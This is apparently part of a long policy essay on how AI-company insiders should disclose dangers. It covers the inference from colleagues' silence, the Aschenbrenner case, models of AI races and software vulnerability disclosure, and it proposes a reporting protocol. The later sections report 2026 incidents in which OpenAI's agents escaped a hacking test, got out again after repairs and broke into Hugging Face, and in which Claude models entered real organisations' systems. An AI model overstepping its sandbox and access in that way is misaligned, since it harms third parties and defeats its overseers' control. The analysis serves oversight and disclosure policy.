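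Shared errors also weaken the remedies. Averaging five estimates cut the chance of a harmful disclosure to 1.3% when the errors were independent, but the chance is nearly 10% when half the error variance is shared. If everyone on a safety team relied on the same flawed test, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the test itself. The evaluator would learn more from one person who had run different trials than from five who had read the same logs.

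When a disclosure needs everyone's consent, the bias runs the other way, towards too much silence, because the most pessimistic judgement decides. Bostrom and colleagues point out that one person can block an action of this kind, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. An AI company may require its lawyers, security staff, communications team and senior managers all to approve a public warning. If five such people would each approve a useful warning 84.1% of the time, it gets out only 42.2% of the time (last row of the table).

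Lentzos would put the burden of proof on researchers, funders and publishers, who would have to show an absence of danger before proceeding. That may suit the synthesis of a virus, which can usually wait another year without much harm. But it would be a bad rule for warnings, because nobody can prove that a disclosure is harmless, and keeping quiet about a dangerous model can also lead to deaths.

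Many companies have both problems, because any one manager can stop an official warning and any one employee can leak. A strict approval process can therefore cause the leaks it is meant to prevent, since it leaves frustrated staff with no other way to give a warning. A better process would let a majority of reviewers approve a warning, or let an insider take it to a regulator after one refusal.

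An insider also has to limit *N* to people who know the secret *and* are free to disclose it. To correct for the curse, an insider might mistakenly set the threshold at 0.83 because four colleagues have seen the same evidence, even though none of them can speak. If the true value of the warning is +1, it then gets out only 57% of the time, compared with 84% if the insider had reasoned as the sole decision-maker.

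### What colleagues' silence is worth

It is tempting to treat silence as a vote against disclosure. If ten people saw the evaluator's logs and none has spoken out, perhaps the danger is smaller than it looks. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, use Bayes' rule to work out when such an inference is sound:

odds after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence if the claim is true ÷ chance of silence if it is false)

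If silence is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds should not move.

Suppose the evaluator thinks it 50% likely, or odds of 1 to 1, that the danger is serious enough to justify a public warning. Suppose also that a colleague who is free to speak would do so 30% of the time if the danger is that serious and 5% of the time if it is not. The chance that the colleague stays silent is then 70% if the danger is that serious and 95% if it is not, so each free colleague who stays silent multiplies the odds by 70/95, or about 0.74.

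- *All ten are free.* Ten silences multiply the odds by 0.047, and the probability of a serious danger falls from 50% to 4.5%.
- *Only two are free.* The other eight would lose their equity if they spoke, and would keep quiet whatever they believed. Their silence multiplies the odds by 1. The two free colleagues multiply them by 0.54, and the probability falls only to 35%.
- *Nobody knows who is free.* If each colleague has a one in five chance of being free, independently of the others, ten silences bring the probability down to 37%.

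The last case is realistic because contracts like OpenAI's old exit agreement hide who has signed them. An observer who assumed all ten were free would put the probability at 4.5% instead of 37%.

Even the first result overstates what the silence of ten colleagues who are free to speak can show. If they all trusted the same mistaken briefing, their silence is little more informative than one person's, and the probability would be about 42%. Some may also have reported the danger confidentially, as a careful insider should, and their public silence would then hide their agreement. Where it is safe, the evaluator should ask whether anyone has already raised the matter and what happened.

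The same caution applies in meetings. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg holds that a speaker may normally presume that silent listeners have not rejected what they heard. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, notes that Goldberg drops this presumption when objecting would have serious consequences for the listener, and argues that silence can express disagreement even when listeners have no such reason to keep quiet. If staff fear for their jobs, a manager who announces that a model is safe and hears no objection has learned little about whether they agree.

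A company's silence can reveal more than its employees' silence. Young and colleagues asked 325 people in Britain to read invented conversations in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. When the politician would have liked to say yes, readers took the silence as a sign that the answer was no. They inferred this more strongly if the politician was the finance minister, who would know, and if the question came in Parliament, where lying was illegal.

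An AI company likewise knows its own test results and would like to call its model safe, but SB 53 bars it from lying about catastrophic risk. If it readily denies other rumours but will not deny that its model helps amateurs make biological weapons, outsiders have some reason to worry. Its refusal gives them no such reason if it declines to comment on any rumour, true or false, as the Atomic Energy Commission usually did with guesses about the bomb.

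## Leopold Aschenbrenner: warning one's own government during an AI race

A government can keep an insider's information from the public, but it may also have a strong reason to use it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, warned the company's board that foreign spies could steal its technology. After OpenAI dismissed him, he published essays urging the United States to take charge of building superhuman AI before China could.

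### The memo and the dismissal

Most of the detail comes from Aschenbrenner's own account, in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithms. He showed it to a few colleagues and senior managers, most of whom called it helpful. After a major security incident some weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members. HR then gave him an official warning. By his account, someone there told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

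OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. The alleged leak was a document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, about the safety and security measures that more advanced AI would need. He said staff did this all the time. He also said the company told him it would have only warned him if he had not already received a warning over the memo.

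Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI alleged the document contained sensitive information and that he denied this. A company spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security, including an incident that she said the company had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined. If both meant the same incident, her account contradicts his order of events.

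Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the document and the personnel records. Both sides may be partly right, since a company can have a real rule against sharing documents and enforce it mainly against people who have annoyed their managers. Aschenbrenner admitted that he had not always been diplomatic. But the memo went no further than the board, which is as far as a worker must go under De George's conditions before considering going public. Punishing an employee for going to the board gives the next worried employee a reason to bypass it.

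### Which parts were trade secrets

The clearest trade secret in the document was a reference to a future computing cluster, from which a rival could have learned about OpenAI's spending and plans. Aschenbrenner said he removed the reference before sharing the document. He left in a link to some internal slides, but outsiders could not open it.

When Aschenbrenner asked OpenAI which part was confidential, it pointed to a line containing a planning date of 2027–2028 for AGI and a remark that there was no timeline for preparedness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what a person can. The date revealed little, because OpenAI had publicly announced a four-year plan in 2023 for learning to control superhuman AI. The outside researchers could still learn from it that the company's internal plans matched its public ones. Confirmation of this kind made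 Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb more sensitive than Ridenour's. The remark about preparedness concerned safety and would not help anyone copy a model.

His ideas about security are harder to classify. General advice to guard the model weights better would not help anyone steal them, but a list of unrepaired gaps would greatly help a thief, whether or not the list was a trade secret.

If staff routinely sent such documents to outsiders from their company accounts, as Aschenbrenner did, OpenAI would also struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep them secret, as trade secret law requires. So by his description, the version he shared contained little or nothing that qualified as a trade secret. It may still have been confidential under his contract, and American whistleblower law does not protect disclosures to outside researchers. He later refused to sign OpenAI's exit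 agreement, giving up equity worth close to $1 million.

### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He extrapolated from growth in computing power and improvements in training methods to argue that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and that AI systems could then take over AI research and produce far more capable successors within about a year. He thought the leading companies guarded their secrets so poorly that China would get them. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and argued that it should, because no start-up could handle superintelligence or hold off a determined foreign intelligence service.

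Aschenbrenner wrote that his essays relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Readers could check his extrapolations without confidential evidence, and his year at OpenAI gave them a reason to take the rest seriously. Fortune (2025) reported that the essays went viral and that he turned them into the investment thesis of a hedge fund. He can therefore profit when others come to believe that AI will be powerful, but he held that view before he had a fund. He had told outside researchers that AGI would become a government project, and he said OpenAI cited those conversations when it fired him.

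That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner may have influenced the recommendation, but the timing does not prove it, since many people in Washington already wanted to compete harder with China.

### Danger and power

People who warn a government that a technology like AI could cause a disaster usually also tell it that whoever controls the technology will be powerful. Roosevelt learned both from Einstein's letter, and the United States later used the atomic bomb on Japan, although fear of a German bomb had prompted the letter.

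Governments have reasons to act on the news about AI's power. Restraint puts a country at a disadvantage and protects everyone, including its rivals, whereas most of the advantage from a new weapon goes to its owner. If officials believe a rival will not stop, the danger also gives them a reason to move faster, because they would rather have the technology themselves.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening in two countries. In the United States, technology lobbyists appear to have reversed a push for regulation by arguing that strict rules would give America's lead to China. The Chinese government retreated from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

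The balance between danger and power depends on what the insider has found. The evaluator's discovery that a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon is bad news for almost any government. If the evaluator had found that the model could break into well-defended foreign networks, an intelligence agency might want to use the model as well as guard against it. It therefore matters which official the insider tells, because a regulator that can delay a release has less use for a hacking tool than a spy agency does.

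### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models race dynamics, in which competitors take fewer precautions for fear that another will get ahead. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone.

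A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. Their choices depend on what they know.

- *Neither team knows any capability, even its own.* Both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety level by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by about 0.05. But it would also add a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing.
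- *Each team knows only its own capability.* Each sets its safety level at half its capability. If the capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4, the stronger team chooses 0.8 and wins, with a 20% risk of disaster.
- *Both teams know both capabilities.* The leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4, the lead is 0.2. If the leader were any safer, the other team could overtake it by dropping all precautions, so the risk is 80%. If the weaker team's capability were only 0.4, the leader could afford complete safety and the risk would be zero.

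The table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the paper's formulas. The last column covers two less hostile teams in a race where cutting corners makes more difference (*e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1).

| What the teams know | Two hostile teams | Three hostile teams | Two less hostile teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 50% | 56% |
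| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 42% |

Among hostile teams, the risk rises with each increase in knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. But the last column shows that in their model it can be safer for teams to know about one another than for each to know only about itself.

The middle column shows that a warning could also do harm by persuading a government to start its own project alongside two existing competitors, which raises the risk whatever the teams know. Aschenbrenner's proposal might have the opposite effect within the United States, because merging the leading companies' work would remove competitors. But the proposal would probably increase enmity with China, which makes the race more dangerous.

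### When knowing about a rival makes the race safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, luck matters too. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the chance that the first wins is

exp(*m* × *k*₁) ÷ [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)]

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6, and almost always when *m* is 30.

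They found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive, above about *m* = 6 in their main example. In less decisive races, states gain more from discovering that they are far apart and relaxing than they lose from discovering that they are close. As in the earlier result, states that do not know even their own capability never run a greater risk than states that do.

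The missile race of the 1950s shows the harm a false belief about a rival can do. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans rushed to catch up. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Someone at an American AI company may likewise know a great deal about its models but little about China's. Insiders should therefore leave guesses about a rival's progress out of a warning, or clearly label them as guesses.

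In both models, every competitor already understands the danger and learns only about capabilities, so neither model fully describes an insider's warning. A government that learned that a training method was far more dangerous than it had thought might choose to be more careful. The models are therefore evidence mainly about the effects of telling a government how powerful AI is, rather than how dangerous it is.

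### Arguments for and against telling the state

The best argument for warning one's own government is that only a government can order a company to delay a release, hunt for foreign spies and negotiate with other states. The argument is especially strong for Aschenbrenner's original complaint, because a government can use its own intelligence to protect model weights, and an insider can warn it without describing how the models work.

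People who would rather not tell the government fear that it will race or classify the work. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from most of Congress, and that Szilard and Einstein lost any say over the bomb after alerting Roosevelt. He quotes Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Saunders's principles call for anyone in a race to write down in advance when they would stop, to check how far the rival has really got, and to try diplomacy even if it seems unlikely to work. An insider can recommend these conditions to a government but cannot enforce them.

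Classification could also silence the person who gave the warning. An employee who can discuss a safety failure with a regulator today might face prosecution for the same conversation once officials classify the subject. On 9 September 2026, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked President Trump to make public his administration's framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The coalition objected to a confidential process that gave the government early access to the models.

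But staying silent prevents a race only if the government would not find out some other way. That might have been true of an obscure fact in nuclear physics in early 1939. By 2026, every major government knew that AI was powerful, so one more insider saying so would hardly change its plans. A specific report of a failed safeguard or a poorly guarded server would give officials new information, mostly about danger. This weakens the case for silence, except when the insider has found a capability that officials do not know about and would want for themselves.

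### *Superintelligence Strategy* and its critics

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued against a Manhattan Project for AI. They wrote that China would notice such a project and might sabotage it rather than accept American dominance. They thought the great powers were already in a position they called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that sought sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to disrupt the work, first with espionage and cyberattacks and perhaps finally by bombing data centres. They wanted governments to maintain this deterrent, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and compete in areas such as chip manufacturing.

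Critics at the research organisation RAND and elsewhere doubted that a state could tell when a rival was close enough to justify an attack, and feared that preparing for sabotage might start a war. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly warns that hedging one state considers reasonable may look like aggression to another. These are strong objections, because deterrence by sabotage depends on accurate knowledge of secret work. They also raise the stakes for insiders, since under such deterrence a leaked remark that a company is months from superintelligence could prompt a rival to attack.

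### Telling several governments at once

An insider might try to avoid favouring one state by warning several governments or an international body at once. Saunders argues that decisions that put the whole world at risk should ideally involve people outside the United States. He accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary, but wants officials who justify it by the risk of leaks to enemies to describe a specific threat.

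For most insiders this would be legally dangerous. The American immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover disclosures to foreign officials, and sharing a trade secret while knowing that it will benefit a foreign government can be economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, and a hostile government would learn how powerful the AI is as well as how dangerous it is.

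Giving different people different parts of the information reduces these problems. The evaluator could warn regulators in several countries that a forthcoming model gives dangerous help with biology, and advise them to ask for its test results before allowing its release. Only the company and one official with the power to act would see the logs. This would still break the NDA, but it would give no government a capability that the others lacked.

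A treaty could make such reports lawful. Baker and colleagues list six ways for states to check compliance with an AI agreement, including whistleblower programmes and devices such as monitors attached to chips. In the whistleblower programmes, staff would report violations privately and within narrow limits. This needs no new technology, but it works only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to report it. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the weaker state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, the pact prevents a race only if the capability gap between the states falls within certain ranges, so negotiators would need good information about each side's capabilities.

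### What governments did in the autumn of 2026

The Trump administration was trying to win the race well before the autumn's warnings. In February 2026, its delegation to a summit in India rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In May, Trump postponed a ceremony for an executive order on AI because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead. Newsday (2026) reported that he signed an order on 2 June that let officials vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if developers agreed.

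*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened next. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems. Trump called the safety warnings a "hoax". On 19 September he promised an "AI Force" and said his administration would not hinder the industry's growth. Six days later, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

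On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes four commitments, including internal controls, outside audits and an independent committee of each company's board. The White House announced no means of enforcing them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the one-page text leaves room for future laws. The vice-president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

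On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", apparently the promised AI Force under a new name. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and its stated aims are to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

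Britain responded differently, by calling for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the call on 30 November 2026, eight weeks after Trump named Clayton. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

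All these responses followed public warnings by insiders, but other things had also happened in the meantime.

| Response | Other likely causes | How far the warnings may have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Force, later Super Intelligence Force | Trump's existing wish to lead in AI, and public anger over data centres | Perhaps the timing, but not the aim of winning |
| White House accord | Disclosures that AI agents had attacked outside systems | Probably in part, since Amodei had called for action and then signed |
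| Britain's proposed compact | The same attacks, and Britain's coming G20 presidency | Unclear, though Burnham shared Coxon's fear of self-improving AI |

Trump called the warnings a hoax, then signed a safety accord in the same month, which is the best evidence that something changed the administration's behaviour. The attacks may have persuaded him more than the warnings did. The change did not extend to binding rules, since Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

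People who distrust warnings to governments would have predicted the choice of an intelligence chief to lead a force meant to keep America ahead. But the administration already had the same priorities in February and May, so the warnings cannot have created them. It also has not adopted Aschenbrenner's plan, since the companies still build the models and largely police themselves.

The events of the autumn also support the argument that companies need a government to coordinate restraint. After Anthropic and OpenAI promised to slow down, four customers filed a proposed class action claiming that the two companies and two others had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. A company may therefore lose customers to its competitors if it slows down alone, or face a lawsuit if it slows down together with them. A law could remove both problems within one country.

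Between countries, Britain's compact would come closest to this, and its promise to disclose risks and incidents could let insiders compare the disclosures with what they know. It has little chance of restraining the leading developers without the United States, which rejected global governance altogether in February. In early December 2026, Burnham had proposed the compact only a few days before. A British official who receives a warning today has no agreement under which to pass it to Washington or Beijing and expect either to act.

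## Software vulnerability disclosure as a model for AI warnings

Software security has an established routine for passing on dangerous information, which governments lack for AI. A researcher who finds a flaw that attackers could use usually tells the company first and gives it a set time to fix the flaw before publishing. Researchers have used this practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for thousands of flaws over more than two decades, so its results are easier to judge than those of the arrangements physicists and biologists improvised.

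### From private report to publication

The best-known intermediary is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. A typical case goes through five steps.

1. **Private report.** The finder sends a technical description to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer group that maintains the software.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The vendor confirms that it has the report and checks whether the flaw is real and how serious it is.
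3. **Deadline.** The finder tells the vendor when the details will become public.
4. **Fix.** The vendor writes a repair, called a patch, and the finder may help to test it.
5. **Publication.** The vendor releases the patch, and an advisory tells users what the risk is and what to install.

If the vendor does not answer, the finder can ask CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that its staff check the report, try to reach the vendor and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt. They can also decline a case, for example because the evidence is weak or few people use the software. The finder may then publish alone, but CERT/CC advises giving users only enough information to protect themselves, without a full working demonstration of the attack.

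Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, sets different deadlines. The table draws on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and Project Zero's policy (2019), which the team has since updated.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days, with or without a patch | 90 days |
| Vendor fixes the flaw in time | Date open to negotiation | Details follow 30 days after the fix |
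| Fix is nearly ready | Date open to negotiation | Up to 14 extra days |
| Attackers already use the flaw | Probably sooner than 45 days | 7 days |
| Fix is unusually hard | Later, for example if an industry standard must change | Rare exceptions, such as 216 days for the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors |
| Who knows before publication | The vendor and trusted people who can help | Normally only the vendor |

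Project Zero adopted deadlines because letting vendors choose when details came out had failed. Its researchers had done that for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months, while some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,867 of 1,927 flaws (96.9%) within the deadlines, counting the extra fortnight. A lone researcher should expect a lower rate, since Project Zero has Google's name behind it and acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of other people's.

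### The quarrel behind the deadline

The deadlines grew out of a dispute among security researchers in the 1990s. Supporters of *full disclosure* published flaws at once, often with working attack code. They argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, that users had a right to protect themselves, and that vendors ignored private reports. Their opponents wanted to keep a flaw secret until a patch existed, because publication revealed it to people who could never have found it themselves.

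In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) used Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers posted software flaws, to announce a compromise. It would publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch, except in unusual circumstances. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected in Government Technology that attackers did not need 45 days. He also thought CERT/CC could not satisfy both camps.

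CERT/CC defends the deadline in its policy on the grounds that, without responsible disclosure, people who find flaws often feel they must publish them to force the vendor to act. A known end date gives them a reason to wait. The same argument applies to AI staff, who have little reason to keep waiting on an internal review that has no deadline.

Project Zero also argues that publishing an unfixed flaw rarely helps attackers much. A real attack usually combines several flaws, and anyone skilled enough to supply the others could probably have found a substitute for the published one. The argument is plausible for most software flaws, but it depends on how much work the attacker still has to do.

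### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025, Google Project Zero began a trial of much earlier notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). The team keeps the list online. One entry lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, reported on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027, without describing what the flaw does.

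The notices are mainly for companies that build products on other companies' software. These companies often learn late that a fix exists, and their customers stay exposed in the meantime. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", but the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* that he had mixed feelings about it.

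Such a notice is an abstracted disclosure that reveals less than even the barest warning the evaluator might write. It is fairly safe because everyone assumes that complex software has flaws and the list is routine. A public notice about a dangerous AI model would attract far more attention if only one appeared each year. If an official listed every accepted report in the same form, including minor ones, each entry would reveal less to attackers.

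### The 2024 proposal for dual-use capabilities

In June 2024, researchers who had interviewed 66 experts in government, industry and elsewhere proposed a similar process for *dual-use* AI capabilities, meaning those that could seriously threaten public safety or security, though some could also help defenders. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and the people who write patches. The proposal assigns three roles.

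- **Finders** discover the capability. They may be the developer's own testers, hired evaluators such as METR, independent researchers or government staff.
- **A coordinator** receives the reports, decides which ones matter and passes them on. The researchers wanted Congress to give a US government body this job.
- **Defenders** act on the reports. They include the agency responsible for the particular risk, AI companies, and others such as the firms that make DNA to order.

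In one of the proposal's examples, a company discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, who informs CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which verifies the result. The public learns of the capability later, because the purpose is to give defenders as much time as possible.

The researchers found four gaps in the arrangements at the time. Evaluators lacked reliable tests and an agreed definition of a dangerous capability. Finders had several reasons not to report to the government. The federal reporting rules, which came from a 2023 executive order, limited what officials could do with the information, and this gap widened when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Finally, no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act on their own. The lack of reliable tests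 and an agreed definition would also make any coordinator's job harder, since companies unsure what to report may send everything to avoid liability, or withhold whatever seems to fall outside the law's protection.

The proposal's best idea is that defence need not depend on the model's developer. If a model can design dangerous DNA, DNA manufacturers can screen their orders more carefully while the developer works on its safeguards. But the extra time helps only while hostile people do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it.

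### Who learned what about Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that AI agents had taken over its copy of Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw the next day, which was the first report to anyone outside OpenAI. According to Willison (2026), JFrog's release notes later listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI. This was ordinary vulnerability disclosure, and it worked because JFrog could repair the flaws in its own software.

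The agents' behaviour had no such owner outside OpenAI. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and decided the test could continue. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, after repairing the known weaknesses, and within two days agents had got out again through a different flaw. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI later accepted that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

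Hugging Face went public first, on 16 July, when its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in. The company did not know whose system it was. It had informed the police and advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July.

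The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that OpenAI's first statement did not say what data the agents had reached, how long they had access or which software was flawed. OpenAI may not yet have known some of this, and leaving out the software's name gave JFrog time to write a patch. A week later, OpenAI (2026) named the software as Artifactory and disclosed that agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's seven-bullet update and described strong pressure on OpenAI to publish more.

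The full account came on 26 August, when OpenAI released a technical report with its post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research, appeared the same day. OpenAI still withheld the name of one affected service, calling it "Organization 1". The public would have learned little about the danger from the name, since the agents had misused one customer's account there and OpenAI found no wider damage.

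### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic's fourth case |
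|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | From April | January |
| When the company identified it | 20 July | 24 July | August |
| When it told those affected | 20 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one of them at first | By 9 September |
| When it told the public | 21 July | 30 July | 9 September |
| What it held back | At first the data reached, the duration and the software's name; later, one service's name | The organisations' names and most transcripts | Most details of the case |

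The two organisations that Anthropic reached by 30 July had not noticed anything, so they could not protect themselves until Anthropic told them. Anthropic let a weekend pass first. Its models had taken passwords and other credentials in some of these cases, so it would have been better to call immediately, even with incomplete facts.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not name the three organisations. Anthropic said it was withholding most transcripts to protect them, and promised to release one with light redactions. Protecting them was a sound reason to withhold the transcripts while the weaknesses remained unfixed, because the transcripts showed how to break in.

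Anthropic's first search missed a batch of records. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company found the fourth case while compiling material for METR to review. Reuters reported on 9 September that Anthropic had notified everyone affected but gave few other details. The victim had waited more than half a year to be notified. The case also supports outside review, since preparing material for METR led to the discovery.

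### Where AI warnings differ from software flaws

Vulnerability disclosure suits incidents like these fairly well, because they had identifiable victims, who could change their passwords and close the gaps once they knew. It suits the evaluator's finding less well.

An AI danger may have no patch. Engineers can block one phrasing of a prompt and leave the model open to a slightly different one. OpenAI's repairs in early July similarly stopped one way out, and the agents found another. If the company has let people download the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Publishing the method after 90 days would then make the public suffer for the company's failure. Project Zero's argument that attackers still have most of the work to do does not apply either, because they can use the evaluator's phrasing as it is. A deadline for a decision, such as delaying the release, can still be useful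 if the method stays secret.

The company may also be the subject of the warning. A software vendor dislikes bad publicity, but it and the person who found the flaw usually both want it fixed. The evaluator's complaint is partly that managers knew about a danger and kept the release date. A private report gives such managers time to fix the problem, but also to prepare a case against the person who reported it. When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero stops waiting and publishes the details, but an AI insider whose company refuses should go to an official and still withhold the method.

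Publishing a software vulnerability helps users because they can install the patch. If an AI model could help someone carry out a biological attack, the potential victims would have no equivalent fix, and they would include people who have never used the model. So the details of how the model could be misused should go to health officials, DNA manufacturers and other AI developers who can reduce the risk.

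The biggest difference between an AI employee and an outside finder of software flaws is the employee's contract. CERT/CC tells finders that they own what they discover and may publish it at any time, though it also warns them to check whether an NDA applies. An AI employee doesn't own what they discover at work and could be fired or sued for publishing it, so their threat to publish on day 45 is not very credible. An official who already has the report can make the same threat without breaking any contract, so the official should set the deadline.

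### A protocol for AI insiders

The following version keeps the private report, the deadline and the coordinator. It assumes a government has appointed an official as coordinator, and the deadline runs from the date of the insider's written report.

| When | Who hears | What they learn | What stays back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | The insider and the company | The contract names the coordinator, permits reports to that official and requires the company to keep test records | – |
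| Day 0 | The company's engineers and a named executive | Everything needed for a repair, including the method | Nothing relevant |
| Day 2, or day 0 if warning the company first would be unsafe | The coordinator | The danger's existence, size and conditions, a proposed remedy, the release date and any reply from the company | The method |
| Within 7 days of the coordinator's receiving the report | One expert with permission to see everything | The logs, and the result of repeating the test on the company's system | No copies leave the company |
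| Once the expert confirms the danger | Defenders | What each can do to reduce the risk | Details they do not need |
| A week before release, or day 45 if the model is already out | The public | The company, the product, the date of the report and whether the concern is still open | The kind of danger, unless people need it to protect themselves |
| 30 days after the repair | The public | The danger's size, its general cause and the company's reply | The method, as long as it works on any available model |

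Known victims should be told immediately, without waiting for the expert. Project Zero allows seven days for flaws that attackers are already using, and that limit seems right for a danger that could kill many people. The 45-day and 30-day periods come from CERT/CC and Project Zero, respectively, but no experience shows that they suit AI, so the coordinator should be able to change them.

The company should be able to attach its own reply to any public notice, as vendors can at CERT/CC. An outside reviewer can also check what the company leaves out of the final account. For example, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that a model might sabotage people's work, and METR's published *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses the redactions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on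 evidence the public could not see, so that readers would know where they had to trust METR.

### The evaluator's three weeks

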